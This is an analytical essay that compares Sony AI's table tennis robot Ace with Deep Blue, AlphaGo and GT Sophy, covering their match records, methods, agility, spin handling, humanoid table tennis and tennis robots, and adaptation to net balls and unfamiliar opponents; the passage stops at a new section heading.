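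Deep Blue played two six-game matches against Kasparov, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In Philadelphia in February 1996, it won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed. Kasparov then won three of the remaining games, drew two and took the match 4 to 2. IBM's team redesigned the machine's chess chips, roughly doubled its speed and worked with grandmasters on how it judged positions. At the rematch in New York in May 1997, each side won one of the first two games and the next three were draws. Deep Blue won the sixth in only 19 moves and took the match 3.5 to 2.5.

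AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, who lost 5–0 in a private match in London in October 2015. DeepMind announced the result three months later, along with a paper in *Nature*. Lee Sedol had seen those games and expected to win at least four out of five when he met AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. But the program had improved a great deal since October. It won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

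| | Deep Blue, 1997 | AlphaGo, 2016 | Ace, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Kasparov, the reigning world champion | Lee Sedol, among the best players of his time | Elite players, and professionals outside the world's top 20 |
| Score | 3.5 to 2.5 | 4 to 1 | 3 of 5 matches against elite players; against professionals, 0 of 2 in April 2025 and 17 of 24 in 2026 |
| Publicity | Public match, announced in advance | Public match, announced in advance | Results published afterwards |
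| Choice of move | Search with a hand-built scoring rule | Search guided by learned networks | Type of shot drawn at random, stroke produced by a learned policy |
| Who made the moves | A person | A person | The robot |
| What each side could see | The whole position | The whole position | Ace measured spin, its opponents judged it by eye |
| What followed | Programs clearly ahead of everyone by about 2006 | Win over the world number one in 2017 | No published match since April 2026 |

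Deep Blue's and AlphaGo's match scores don't prove much by themselves. Deep Blue won two of the three games that had a winner, and a player equal to its opponent would win at least two of three half the time. An equal of Lee Sedol would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, and the 95% interval for AlphaGo's true win rate runs from 38% to 96%. Ace's three wins in five are weaker evidence than AlphaGo's four in five, but all three results come from small samples.

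Ace's wins differ from Deep Blue's in the strength of the opponents. Even a lucky win over Kasparov showed roughly how computers compared with the best chess players, because a machine that was only his equal would still play at the level of the world champion. A machine equal to Sony's elite players is a strong amateur, so Ace could be better than every player it met in April 2025 and still be far from the top of table tennis.

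### Whether people ever caught up again

In chess, top players could still draw matches against leading programs for several years after Deep Blue's 1997 win. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew matches with two programs in 2003. In 2005 the computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten, 5.5 to 0.5. The next year Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then the undisputed champion, 4 to 2. After that, top players largely stopped playing serious matches on even terms against the best programs.

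The gap has since grown very large. As Walia notes, modern chess programs far exceed human ratings. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player whose opponent is rated d points higher can expect to score this share of the available points:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

The highest chess rating any person has reached is 2882, and the leading programs are rated around 3600. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent is expected to score fewer than two points in 100 games. Programs earn their ratings mostly against each other, so the two scales don't match exactly. But even if the real gap were half as large, the person would score only about 12 points in 100 games.

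Go took much less time. Around New Year 2017, an improved AlphaGo won 60 fast online games against many leading professionals without a loss. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0. Later that year DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games and won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. Lee retired in 2019, saying that AI could not be defeated. That is true of ordinary play, although a few people have since beaten strong Go programs by exploiting a specific weakness.

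These later results made the two matches landmarks. If Kasparov had won his next three matches against computers, Deep Blue's 1997 win would probably look like an upset.

Ace has improved too, from winning one of seven games against professionals in April 2025 to winning 37 of 53 a year later. But its published record stops with Hirano's defeat on 21 April 2026, and no other laboratory seems to have built a robot with comparable results. Stone told Sony AI's blog that "there's nobody else who has such a robot". Confirmation by a rival team is much harder to get than in board games, where the team needs only computers.

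Chess and Go players now train with programs that are stronger than they are, and table tennis players could soon train with robots too. Hirano told Sony AI that she had never seen adult players use table tennis machines, but that even top players could practise with Ace.

### How each machine chose its moves

Deep Blue looked ahead. For each move it could make, it considered the opponent's possible replies, then its own next moves, and so on. At the end of each line it scored the position by adding up thousands of features, such as the safety of the king, each with its own weight:

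score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

People chose Deep Blue's features, and the team set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Deep Blue then worked backwards from the scores, on the assumption that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest.

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking 12 single moves ahead produces 35¹², or about three billion billion, final positions. A program can skip most of them, because once one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative, the other replies to it don't matter. In the best case this cuts the number to about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's as two. Deep Blue would therefore take about 18 seconds to search 3.7 billion positions. With the 250 or so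 legal moves of a typical Go position, the same search would take four weeks.

AlphaGo therefore had to be much more selective. One network, trained on human games, gave every legal move a prior probability P of being worth considering. Another, trained on games that the program had played against itself, estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The search ran through the game thousands of times, and at each position it followed the move with the largest value of

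Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of the lines tried so far through that move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The search tries moves with a high P early. As n grows, the second part shrinks, and whether the search keeps trying the move depends more on Q. At the end, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

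Ace chooses its type of shot at random, and no part of the system that Sony describes compares possible shots by predicting the opponent's replies. Such a comparison would be hard to add, because the rules of chess determine exactly which position follows a move, whereas a table tennis program would need to predict how well a particular person will return a particular ball.

The nearest equivalent to Ace in Go is a network that plays without search. DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's network this way, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, and it had a rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. The lower rating is only slightly below DeepMind's rating for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. A trained network can thus reach roughly professional level without search, which makes Ace's results less surprising. The 2,130-point gain from search suggests how much planning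 might improve Ace, though nobody knows whether it would help as much in table tennis.

The three wins were evidence of different things. Deep Blue showed that fast search and a scoring rule written by experts were enough to beat the best chess player. AlphaGo showed that a program could learn the judgement that experts had been unable to write down. This result was more general, and DeepMind soon used a similar method for chess and the Japanese board game shogi. Ace is evidence that a policy trained in simulation can control a fast robot arm well enough to challenge professionals, given very good sensors. Sony AI similarly describes its contribution as the combination of sensing, learning and hardware.

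### From board games to simulated racing

Sony places its own racing program, GT Sophy, between AlphaGo and Ace. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) described how GT Sophy learned to race cars in the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*. Dürr, Stone and Spranger worked on both GT Sophy and Ace.

Racing added difficulties that board games don't have. The car keeps moving while the program decides, steering and speed vary continuously, and drivers may not simply push others off the track. Stewards judge collisions by loosely defined rules of sportsmanship, so the team had to find a reward that made Sophy competitive without making it reckless. But the game gave Sophy a map of the track and the exact positions and speeds of nearby cars, while Ace had to get equivalent information from cameras and then move a real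 arm.

On 2 July 2021 Sophy beat three of the world's top drivers in separate time trials, by margins of 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. In team races at the same event, four copies of Sophy faced four of the best Japanese drivers and lost 86 points to 70. Sophy's speed over a single lap was evidently not enough to win in traffic. Sophy's developers enlarged the network and improved the training, including the mix of opponents it trained against, and Sophy won the rematch in October 104 to 52.

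Sophy needed a mixture of opponents because racing against copies of itself had prepared it badly for people. A human driver may brake slightly earlier before a corner than Sophy would, and a program unprepared for this runs into the back of the car. Some situations, such as overtaking from another car's slipstream on a long straight, came up too rarely for Sophy to learn from, so the team set them up on purpose. Sony later started Ace's simulated practice from balls that people had hit, which deals with much the same problem.

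Sony AI's page on Ace generously credits Sophy with having "mastered high-speed strategy", while Wurman and colleagues described it as "lacking strategic savvy". Sophy overtook at the first opportunity, even where this left the other driver room to pass it again on the same straight. It also fought to pass cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, instead of waiting.

The list of landmarks is also selective. Wurman and colleagues placed Sophy after chess, Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, poker and the video game *StarCraft*. Four years later, Sony mainly presented Ace as following Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Sophy, a shorter list that makes Sony's share of the history look larger. Still, Sophy belongs in an account of Ace. Sophy beat the same team that had beaten it three months earlier, whereas Ace has yet to beat a professional who won their first meeting. According to GTPlanet's *Gran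 Turismo 7’s Sophy AI Project Turns Five Years Old*, Sophy has also gone from a research experiment to a permanent part of the game.

### Skill, tactics and strategy

Stone divides table tennis into skill (the stroke itself), tactics (choices within a rally) and strategy (the plan for a match), which is useful for comparing Ace with Deep Blue and AlphaGo.

Deep Blue and AlphaGo had no skill in this sense, since a person moved the pieces for them. They won by choosing better moves, which corresponds most closely to tactics. In 1997, people largely handled Deep Blue's strategy over the match, because the rules allowed IBM's engineers to adjust the computer between games. Most of Ace's reinforcement learning, by contrast, went into skill. Bezmalinović reports that Ace's makers think it needs better tactics and strategy, as well as better strokes, to reach world class.

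Other statements from Sony are less clear about this. In Sony AI's announcement, Dürr said that the robot's wins showed it "matching or exceeding the reaction time and decision making of humans". The measurements support the claim about reaction time. The only evidence for the claim about decision making is that Ace won, and it could have won because it saw the ball better and missed less often. The project page calls the level of the program that picks the type of shot "strategic decision-making", but Ace makes that choice by sampling.

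The boundary between skill and tactics is somewhat blurred. In three of the nine skills that Ace used in 2026, the policy could choose the spin, and it also decides when to hit the ball and how to position the arm. A good player would call some of these choices tactical, but they concern how to deal with the current ball, while a chess player's choices mostly concern what will happen several moves later.

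### Move 37 and the early backspin shot

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of its second game against Lee, when it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals would normally play closer to the edge in that position, and AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human making the move at about one in 10,000. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to answer, and the stone turned out to be well placed for fighting that developed much later.

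Ace's counterpart is a shot seen by Kinjiro Nakamura, who competed at the 1992 Olympics. According to Griffiths, Ace took the ball early and gave it backspin in a way that was new to Nakamura. Nakamura said that "no one else would have been able to do that" and that he had not thought it possible, but that since the robot had done it, a human might be able to do it too. O'Brien reports that his remarks appear in the *Nature* paper.

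In both cases, a program trained by trial and error did something that an expert would not have tried. Ace's most admired shot may have come from its habit of hitting the ball soon after the bounce, which Dürr dislikes.

But anyone can put a stone on the fifth line. Move 37 surprised people because it was a good idea, and professionals could study it the same evening and use it the next day. They did adopt several of AlphaGo's ideas, such as invading the corner very early in the game. The surprise in Ace's shot was that it could be played at all. To copy it, a player needs the timing and wrist control, and has to judge the incoming spin without Ace's sensors. Nakamura's guess that people can learn it is reasonable, but there is no report yet of anyone doing so.

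There is also less evidence for the claim about Ace's shot than for the one about AlphaGo's move 37. It comes from one expert watching one rally, while thousands of players and several generations of stronger programs have examined move 37. The word "impossible" in the headlines was the expert's, and it described what he had believed before the rally. Griffiths turned his remark into a claim that "human experts" had thought the shot physically impossible.

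### Disputes and openness

The 1997 match ended in a dispute. In the second game, Kasparov offered Deep Blue a chance to win pawns, which computers of the time usually took, but it made a quiet move that shut down his counterplay. He later resigned in a position that analysts thought he might have been able to draw. Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had intervened and asked to see the machine's records. IBM did not hand them over as he wished during the match, so he had no way to test his suspicion then, though the company published them later. IBM also turned down his request for another match and retired Deep Blue. Kasparov largely withdrew the accusation two decades later.

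Kasparov also complained that he had no recent games by Deep Blue to study, while IBM could study his whole career. Ace's opponents could make a similar complaint.

Sony has handled its critics much better. It kept playing after the matches in the *Nature* paper, named its opponents and published the scores of matches that Ace lost badly. Its engineers discuss the robot's faults in public. Maeda told Sony AI's blog that opponents "reveal flaws that weren't visible before" and that he had never seen a lost game as a real setback. None of the players appears to have accused Sony of cheating.

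In some ways, however, the older matches were more open. Kasparov and Lee played in front of reporters on dates announced in advance, so neither company could have hidden a defeat. Anyone can also replay every move of those games and check it with a modern program. For Ace, the public has only scores and selected video. Sony's cameras recorded the path and spin of the ball, and releasing those measurements for complete matches would let outsiders see how Ace won its points.

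### How well the analogy holds

Stone's comparison with Deep Blue has considerable merit. Deep Blue was also a special-purpose machine that a large company built over many years, and it also won narrowly. People who accept a single close match as a landmark in chess can hardly dismiss Ace for its short record. Ace's better vision and faster reactions are not a decisive objection either. By Schaeffer's figures, Deep Blue examined 100 million times as many positions per second as Kasparov, whereas Ace reacts about 11 times as fast as an elite player. Billingsley's phrase "sledgehammer techniques" describes Deep Blue at least as well as it describes Ace.

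Ace also did its own sensing and moving, which people did for Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Walia writes that the earlier wins happened in "controlled, digital environments". Those games were played on real boards, but the programs received each position as exact data. Ace had to find a spinning ball and hit it with a moving racket, and errors in its measurements or its arm could lose the point. If the sequence of landmarks is about what kinds of task machines can do, table tennis extends it further than another board game would have.

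The first argument against the comparison is that Deep Blue and AlphaGo showed that a machine could beat the best human players. After Kasparov lost, nobody could say that a better chess player would have won. But when Ace beat Hirano, 30 women ranked above her, and the highest-ranked man in Ace's published matches of 2026 was 193rd.

Deep Blue's speed also gave it a different kind of advantage from Ace's. Kasparov had the same information about the position, but Deep Blue could calculate further from it, which is a large part of what chess tests. Reading spin is part of table tennis too, but Ace read it with equipment around the court that no player has. The comparison with the earlier programs implies that Ace won through intelligence, and this equipment makes that harder to conclude.

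On balance, Ace is comparable to Deep Blue and AlphaGo in the kind of problem it tackled, but not in the level it reached. Nature Asia used a more cautious description, an "important milestone" for AI in complicated, interactive real-world tasks, and attributed it to the paper.

### Nearer to 1996 or to 1997?

Ace's record is closer to Deep Blue's 1996 loss to Garry Kasparov than to its 1997 win over him. In April 2025 Ace won a game against a professional but lost both of its matches against professionals. Its engineers then improved it, as IBM's did with Deep Blue, though mostly by retraining it rather than redesigning it. The improved Ace won most of its matches against professionals in 2026. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a rematch, and Sony has published no rematch between Ace and Ando, Sone, Yoshimura or Ono, the four professionals who have beaten Ace without losing to it.

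Even the comparison with Deep Blue's 1996 match is generous to Ace, because Deep Blue lost that match to Kasparov, the best player in the world. A closer precedent is Deep Thought, which part of the same team had built earlier at Carnegie Mellon. In 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Kasparov beat it twice the following year, and eight more years passed before Deep Blue won its match against him. The closest precedent from AlphaGo is its 5–0 win over Fan Hui, a professional well below the top, in a private match that DeepMind also revealed later in *Nature*.

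To equal Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov, Ace would have to play the world number one in a match announced beforehand, probably a longer one than Sony has held so far. Hirano's estimate suggests that the women's number one would be the more realistic opponent. Match length matters because a strong player can learn a lot from losing. Deep Blue won the first game against Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, and would have won the match if it had been only one game long. Kasparov had five more games to find its weaknesses, and he lost none of them.

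## What the wins show about agility

Ace beat elite players in April 2025 even though, by JST's figures, its fastest shot (16.4 metres per second) was slower than the fastest human shot it returned (19.6 metres per second). The evidence for its agility is therefore mainly how often it reached difficult balls and returned them.

### How Ace wins points

The consumer technology site Techlicious reports that the human players hit their winning shots significantly harder than their other shots, while Ace's winning shots were "statistically identical" to its ordinary ones. That phrase is a little strong, because 20 games are too few to rule out a small difference. But Ace evidently had no equivalent of the smash that people use to end a point.

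Ace varied its spin and kept the ball in play until its opponent missed. Nature Asia attributes Ace's points to diverse spin rather than simply to faster shots. According to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*, Ace scored with several kinds of shots, while people scored against it mostly with fast topspin.

Rallies against Ace lasted five shots on average, compared with 3.9 between human players, according to Techlicious. If each shot has the same chance of ending the rally, that chance is about 26% between humans and 20% against Ace. The longer rallies don't prove that Ace was steadier than its opponents, who hit some of the extra shots and may have found Ace's slower balls easier to return.

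Sony AI puts Ace's return rate at over 75% for spins of up to 450 rad/s. That limit is about 72 revolutions per second, under half the 160 that top players reach, and the announcement gives no rate for heavier spin. A player can fail to return up to one ball in four and still win, because nearly every rally ends with a failed return. The 26% figure suggests that people fail about as often against each other, though the comparison is rough because that figure also covers serves. Ace's return rate looks like that of a good human player and is not superhuman.

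The 19.6 metres per second figure is a maximum, so it shows that Ace returned at least one ball that fast, but not how often it could.

Ace tends to hit the ball soon after the bounce, which also gives the opponent less time. Suppose the ball comes off the table at 10 metres per second and Ace hits it half a metre earlier than a person would. The ball reaches the racket 0.05 seconds sooner. If Ace returns it at 15 metres per second, the half metre cut from the return path saves another 0.03 seconds. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) write in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that the ball often spends less than 0.25 seconds in flight between shots, so losing 0.08 seconds matters a great deal. Early contact leaves Ace less time too, but this is less of a problem for a robot that reacts in 20 milliseconds than for a person.

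### Speed and spin in 2026

By spring 2026 Ace matched the shot speed of the professionals it played but not their heaviest spin, according to Sony AI.

In April 2026, Stone had given Ace more credit, telling Sony AI's blog that it now hit with as much force and spin as people. He was referring to improvements made by December 2025, and he may have been right about elite players. The professionals of 2026 were stronger than Ace's opponents of April 2025, most of whom were elite players. They put substantially more spin on the ball but hit it no faster, so speed, in which Ace has caught up, seems to matter less than spin. Sony suggests that more spin could raise Ace's level further.

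Serves are an exception. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) reports serves with up to 550 rad/s of spin, or about 88 revolutions per second, and speeds of up to 6.7 metres per second. The paper compares Ace's serves with 1,243 serves that professionals hit against the robot. From February 2026 on, Ace's had more spin. Unlike a rally, a serve gives the arm time to wind up and a slowly falling ball to hit.

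The extra spin did not win points by itself. In February, when Ace's serves first had more spin than the professionals', only two of its 125 serves won the point outright. In March the engineers favored sidespin and topspin serves and dropped those that had tended to lose points, and 23 of 109 serves won outright. The opponents were different too, so the new selection may not explain the whole improvement. But a receiver who knows what is coming can evidently return a serve that spins extremely fast.

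The arm is fast enough for most exchanges. Mukai and colleagues had it make full swings every 0.8 seconds, and the centre of the racket reached 22 metres per second. They also timed two players from a Japanese professional league. In match rallies, each player hit the ball every 1.01 seconds on average and every 0.67 seconds at the quickest. Ace therefore has to shorten its swing in the fastest exchanges.

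Mukai and colleagues suggest that the present arm, with more match data and better policies, could beat the world's top-ranked man, though they add that top players' adaptability might prevent it. This is a guess about an opponent far stronger than any man Ace has beaten. If Sony is right about the importance of spin, Ace would also have to put much more spin on its rally shots with the same motors.

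### The difference from a factory arm

A factory robot repeats one path, so an engineer can plan the movement, run it slowly, and measure and correct the errors before the robot works at full speed. On a car assembly line, each body arrives in the same place. In a rally, Ace can't finish planning the path of its next stroke until the opponent has hit the ball, and it has to play that stroke at full speed the first time. Spranger called speed "that is not predetermined" one of the last frontiers in robotics.

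The serve is Ace's only stroke that works like a factory movement. The arm plays back a stored motion and doesn't correct it if the ball is slightly out of place. Torrente and colleagues generated 100 such motions in simulation, but only 54 worked on the real arm. One reason was that even when the arm repeated exactly the same toss, the ball's position after 0.7 seconds varied by about a centimetre in every direction. In a rally the ball may arrive more than a metre to either side, so a stored swing would be useless.

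Responding quickly also makes precision harder. At top speed, Ace's racket trails up to 12.8 centimetres behind the position the computer commanded, nearly twice the distance from the centre of the blade to its edge. A program that ignored this lag would miss the ball. Mukai and colleagues traced most of it to a delay of less than 6 milliseconds and built such delays into the simulator, so the policy learned to play with them.

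Some of Ace's advantage over factory robots is mechanical. According to Mukai and colleagues, no industrial robot on the market has the acceleration, speed and reach to play professionals. They also mention earlier experiments in which a commercial arm stopped with an alarm because its motors could not handle the air resistance on the racket, which was only about six newtons. Spranger's contrast between fast factory arms and adaptive ones is correct, but Ace needed a faster arm as well as better control.

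### What the rails and the cameras do for Ace

Ace never has to keep its balance, because its rails carry the forces of its swings into the floor. A person who swings an arm forward pushes the rest of the body back, and has to brace against the floor, shift weight and recover before the next shot. A two-legged robot has the same problem, and because it can only push against the ground, it will slip or tip over if it swings too hard. Sony designed Ace to cover a 3.6 by 3.6 metre square that includes its half of the table, which leaves about 2.2 metres behind the table's end.

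Ace's cameras are fixed and have a clear view from several sides. A human player's eyes move with the head during every stroke, and the player's own arm sometimes blocks the view. Torrente and colleagues confirm that the cameras can also follow the opponent's body and racket, but they do not explain how the rally policy uses this information.

Ace's wins are therefore evidence that a fixed installation can be agile within its own court. They don't show whether a legged robot with onboard cameras could do the same, but several laboratories have begun to work on that question.

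### Humanoids at the table

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HITTER*, taught table tennis to a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. One program predicted the ball's path and worked out where, when and how fast the racket should meet it. A network trained by reinforcement learning then moved the robot's 29 joints to make that stroke and keep the robot upright. When the researchers threw 26 balls to different places, the robot returned 24. It also kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person.

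These balls were much easier than the ones Ace faced. Su and colleagues describe table tennis as a game with ball speeds of over 5 metres per second, a quarter of the speed in top-level play. Their robot did return some smashes, hitting the ball as little as 0.42 seconds after the opponent did. It always hit the ball level with its end of the table, so if the opponent stood between the far end and a metre behind it, a smash that took 0.42 seconds averaged between 6.5 and 9 metres per second. The human partner also had to avoid hitting short balls, which the robot could not reach, and had to start every rally because the robot could not serve.

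Nine external cameras tracked the ball, which the researchers had covered with reflective tape. In *SMASH*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such help. Their robot, also a G1, located the ball with a two-lens camera on its head and worked out its own position with another camera pointed down at markers on the table. They describe it as the first humanoid to play consecutive shots using only its own sensors, and it could play outdoors. In a 50-minute test, it touched 93.7% of 642 balls but returned only 59.7%. It returned 66.7% on its forehand but 38.9% on its backhand, partly because its arm often blocked the camera during backhand strokes.

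A humanoid has since won complete games against a person. *From Hitter to Player* describes a G1 that had beaten a recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9 by October 2026, again with external tracking of the ball. Three games against one person are weak evidence of the robot's level, but it seems closer to that of DeepMind's arm than to Ace's.

Doubles requires more footwork, because partners take turns hitting the ball and must get out of each other's way. In *PingpongDuo* (2026), two humanoids hit more than ten balls in alternation, and one took 2.4 seconds to move aside and come back, a cycle of 2.15 metres. At the pace Mukai and colleagues measured in professional singles, each partner would have about two seconds between shots.

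The largest public test so far was the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, where table tennis was an official event for the first time. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, reports that all twelve teams used the same full-size humanoid and competed mainly on software. A team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong's SMASH team 2–0 in the final. An organiser said the robots might have only about 0.3 seconds to perceive the ball, predict its path and complete the swing.

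The results rank the teams against each other but do not show how any of them would do against people. The closest comparison came at the opening ceremony, when Expedition A3, a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot, rallied with Olympic champion Ding Ning. Global Times calls the exchanges fast but gives no score, ball speed or rally length. A champion can easily place the ball where a robot will reach it, so a good rally with her is not evidence that the robot could win a point from her.

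The table sets these results beside Ace's.

| Robot | Where the cameras were | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ace, April 2025 (Sony AI) | Around the court | Returned over 75% of opponents' balls at up to 450 rad/s |
| G1 (Su and colleagues) | Around the court | Returned 24 of 26 thrown balls |
| G1 (Ren and colleagues) | On the robot | Returned 59.7% of 642 launched balls |
| G1 (*From Hitter to Player*) | Around the court | Won three games against a recreational player |

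The G1's 92% (24 out of 26) isn't directly comparable with Ace's 75%, because Ace faced experts who were trying to make it miss, while the G1 received thrown balls with little spin.

### Tennis on two legs

Tennis gives a robot more time but also more ground to cover. Ignoring drag, a ball at 100 kilometres per hour takes about 0.86 seconds to travel the length of a tennis court, six times as long as a hard-hit drive takes to cross a table tennis table. Getting to the ball is the harder part, so tennis tests a robot's footwork better than table tennis does.

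At the same opening ceremony, a humanoid from the Chinese company Galbot played the former tennis champion Zheng Jie. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes forehand and backhand rallies, a lunge that drew cheers, and a high, looping ball that left the robot flat on its back, though it got up within seconds. The article compares the match to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, as Sony did with Ace, but doesn't report a score. It also says the robot served at over 100 kilometres per hour and that these serves left it little time to react. A robot doesn't have to react to its own serves, so the speed may be that of Zheng's.

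Published experiments are more modest. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) shows a real humanoid, tracked by a motion-capture system, returning balls in rallies. *ATHLETE* (2026) also used motion capture. The researchers threw balls to the robot's forehand and backhand sides, then had people with different levels of tennis experience rally with it. An experienced partner is better at sending the ball to a convenient place, so a long rally can reflect the partner's skill as well as the robot's. In training, the ATHLETE robot received no extra reward for speed once its return was travelling towards the target at 3.5 metres per second, a gentle pace for tennis.

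*Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots with Adaptive Motion Planning* (2026) reports a trade-off between style and mobility. Its method produced continuous, humanlike strokes, but the robot missed more of the distant balls. For the serve, the robot tossed the ball with a mechanical hand so heavy that a professional's arm swing might have caused a collision. The researchers switched to an amateur's motion with less swing, and nine of ten serves then succeeded.

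### Body, sensing and control

Ren and colleagues' experiments help separate some of the causes of the gap. They tested the same robot with motion capture and with its own cameras, using 20 balls each time. It touched almost every ball in both tests, but returned 18 with motion capture and 12 with its own cameras. If the cameras made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time, so this comparison alone is inconclusive. The 642-ball test supports it, because the robot again returned about 60% with its own cameras. At the Beijing games, the Hong Kong team connected its robot to motion capture, although the team had designed the system to work without it.

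The humanoids' other sensing problem is spin. Su and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, *From Hitter to Player* and *PingpongDuo* all left it out of their models of the ball's flight. That works for gentle rallies but would fail against Ace's opponents. A ball travelling at 10 metres per second with 72 revolutions per second of sidespin could plausibly have a lift coefficient of 0.25. The air would then accelerate it sideways at about 7 metres per second squared, so it would drift about 22 centimetres in a quarter of a second. A robot that ignored the spin would miss the ball. Even if it reached the ball, the spin would send the return off at an unexpected angle.

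Errors in carrying out the stroke also matter. Ren and colleagues measured the difference between the racket's planned and actual velocity at contact. To exclude ball-tracking errors, they first tested the robot with imaginary balls whose exact position the computer supplied.

| Test | Average error in racket velocity |
|---|---|
| Simulated robot, imaginary ball | 0.33 m/s |
| Real robot, imaginary ball | 0.92 m/s |
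| Real robot, real ball, motion capture | 1.19 m/s |
| Real robot, real ball, own cameras | 1.55 m/s |

About half of the total increase came from replacing the simulated body with the real one, before the robot had to track a real ball, so better cameras would not remove that half. It arose because it is hard to predict how a standing body with 29 joints will respond to a command. Ace has eight joints, a stiff arm and a base that can't tip over, so Sony could model its movements much more accurately.

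The learning method explains less of the gap. Su and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both trained their controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a critic that received information the policy did not have, much as Sony did. But their robots updated their commands more slowly than Ace. Su and colleagues' controller sent new joint positions 50 times a second, so the interval between commands was about as long as Ace's reaction time. A faster controller would help only if the robot's motors and balance could keep up.

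A robot's body limits its reach. Zhang reports that balls close to the net were among the hardest for the robots in Beijing, because a robot that stretches too far may hit the table or fall. Ace's designers avoided the problem by mounting the arm on a beam that can extend over the table. Better software would not give a humanoid this reach, so it would have to step in, lean over the table and get back in time for the next ball, as people do.

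## What the wins show about adaptability

### A ball off the net

Ace's best-known response to a surprise came when an elite player's shot clipped the top of the net and changed direction. Walia writes that Ace reacted almost instantly, returned the ball and won the point. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) includes a video from the *Nature* paper that shows the arm changing course partway through this return.

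Balls that clip the net are so hard to return that a player who wins a point with one customarily raises a hand in apology. A ball that leaves the net at 10 metres per second travels the 1.37 metres to the end of the table in 137 milliseconds. An elite player needs about 230 milliseconds to react, so a person can return it only from well behind the table or by luck. Ace reacts in 20.2 milliseconds, which leaves it about 117 milliseconds to move.

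A small deflection off the net is enough to make a robot miss if it settled on its stroke when the opponent hit the ball. If the net added one metre per second to the ball's sideways speed, the ball would be 14 centimetres off its original path by the end of the table, about twice the distance from the centre of the racket to its edge.

Ace's policy doesn't settle on a stroke. It turns the latest measurements into the next small movement, then does the same again with newer ones. The cameras take a picture every five milliseconds, so in this example more than 20 pictures taken after the deflection can still affect the stroke. The earliest ones give only a rough idea of the new path. If each measured position is off by about a millimetre, a velocity worked out from two pictures is off by about

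√2 × 0.001 m / 0.005 s ≈ 0.28 m/s

By the end of the table, that error has grown to about 4 centimetres. Fitting a line through five pictures reduces it to about 8 millimetres. Ace can therefore start moving roughly the right way after two pictures and correct itself as the estimate improves. This calculation ignores the bounce, which adds more error.

The privileged critic, the second network that sees the exact state of the simulation, helped with this return indirectly, by training a policy that makes good use of late information. TechRadar credits the critic with the return itself, but Sony uses the critic only in training, so it can't have helped Ace locate the deflected ball.

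Sony AI presents the net ball as evidence that its approach can "generalize to situations that are both rare and hard to model in simulation". This is partly right. A ball hitting a flexible net is hard to simulate, but Ace doesn't have to predict the collision. Once the ball clears the net, it flies like any other ball, and the policy has practised on a great many of those. However, the arm is already moving toward the wrong place. Few simulated rallies would have put it in that position, unless Sony included such deflections, so its recovery is some evidence of generalization.

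Circuit Digest describes this kind of adaptation as rare among systems trained in simulation. The film shows that Ace can return a net ball, but Sony hasn't said how many it faced or what share it returned.

### Opponents it had never met

Ace also had to adapt to different players. It had never played any of the eight professionals it faced in 2026, and it won its first match against six of them. Because there were only eight players, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate in first meetings is wide, from 41% to 93%. Even 41% would be a good result for a robot playing unfamiliar professionals.

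Much of Ace's adaptability comes from its training. It practised on shots that people had played, so a new opponent mostly sends it familiar shots in a new mixture.

Ace also has less to learn about each opponent than a person does. Two servers may produce the same spin with very different motions, and a human receiver has to learn to read both. Ace measures the ball's spin directly, so the two serves are nearly the same problem for it. Some of its success against unfamiliar opponents therefore comes from sensors that reduce its need to adapt.

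The approach should work less well for shots outside the range Ace has practised. Walia reports that professionals took advantage of its trouble with "extreme or highly deceptive shots". The professionals in April 2025 hit balls that few people in the training data could have produced, which explains the trouble with extreme shots. The trouble with deceptive shots is more puzzling, because a misleading swing should hardly matter to a robot that can wait for the ball. Ace may rely on the opponent's movements more than Sony's descriptions suggest, or the deceptive shots may have been balls that curved or bounced unusually.

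Ono's three straight wins in March 2026 could be another sign of a gap in the training, although he may just have played very well. Sony AI gives the professionals' rankings but doesn't describe their styles, so it is unclear whether Ace has played a defender who slices the ball from far behind the table, or someone whose racket has long rubber pimples. These send spin back very differently from ordinary rubber. Many club players find such opponents difficult until they have played several, and Ace may need the same experience.

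### Does Ace learn during a match?

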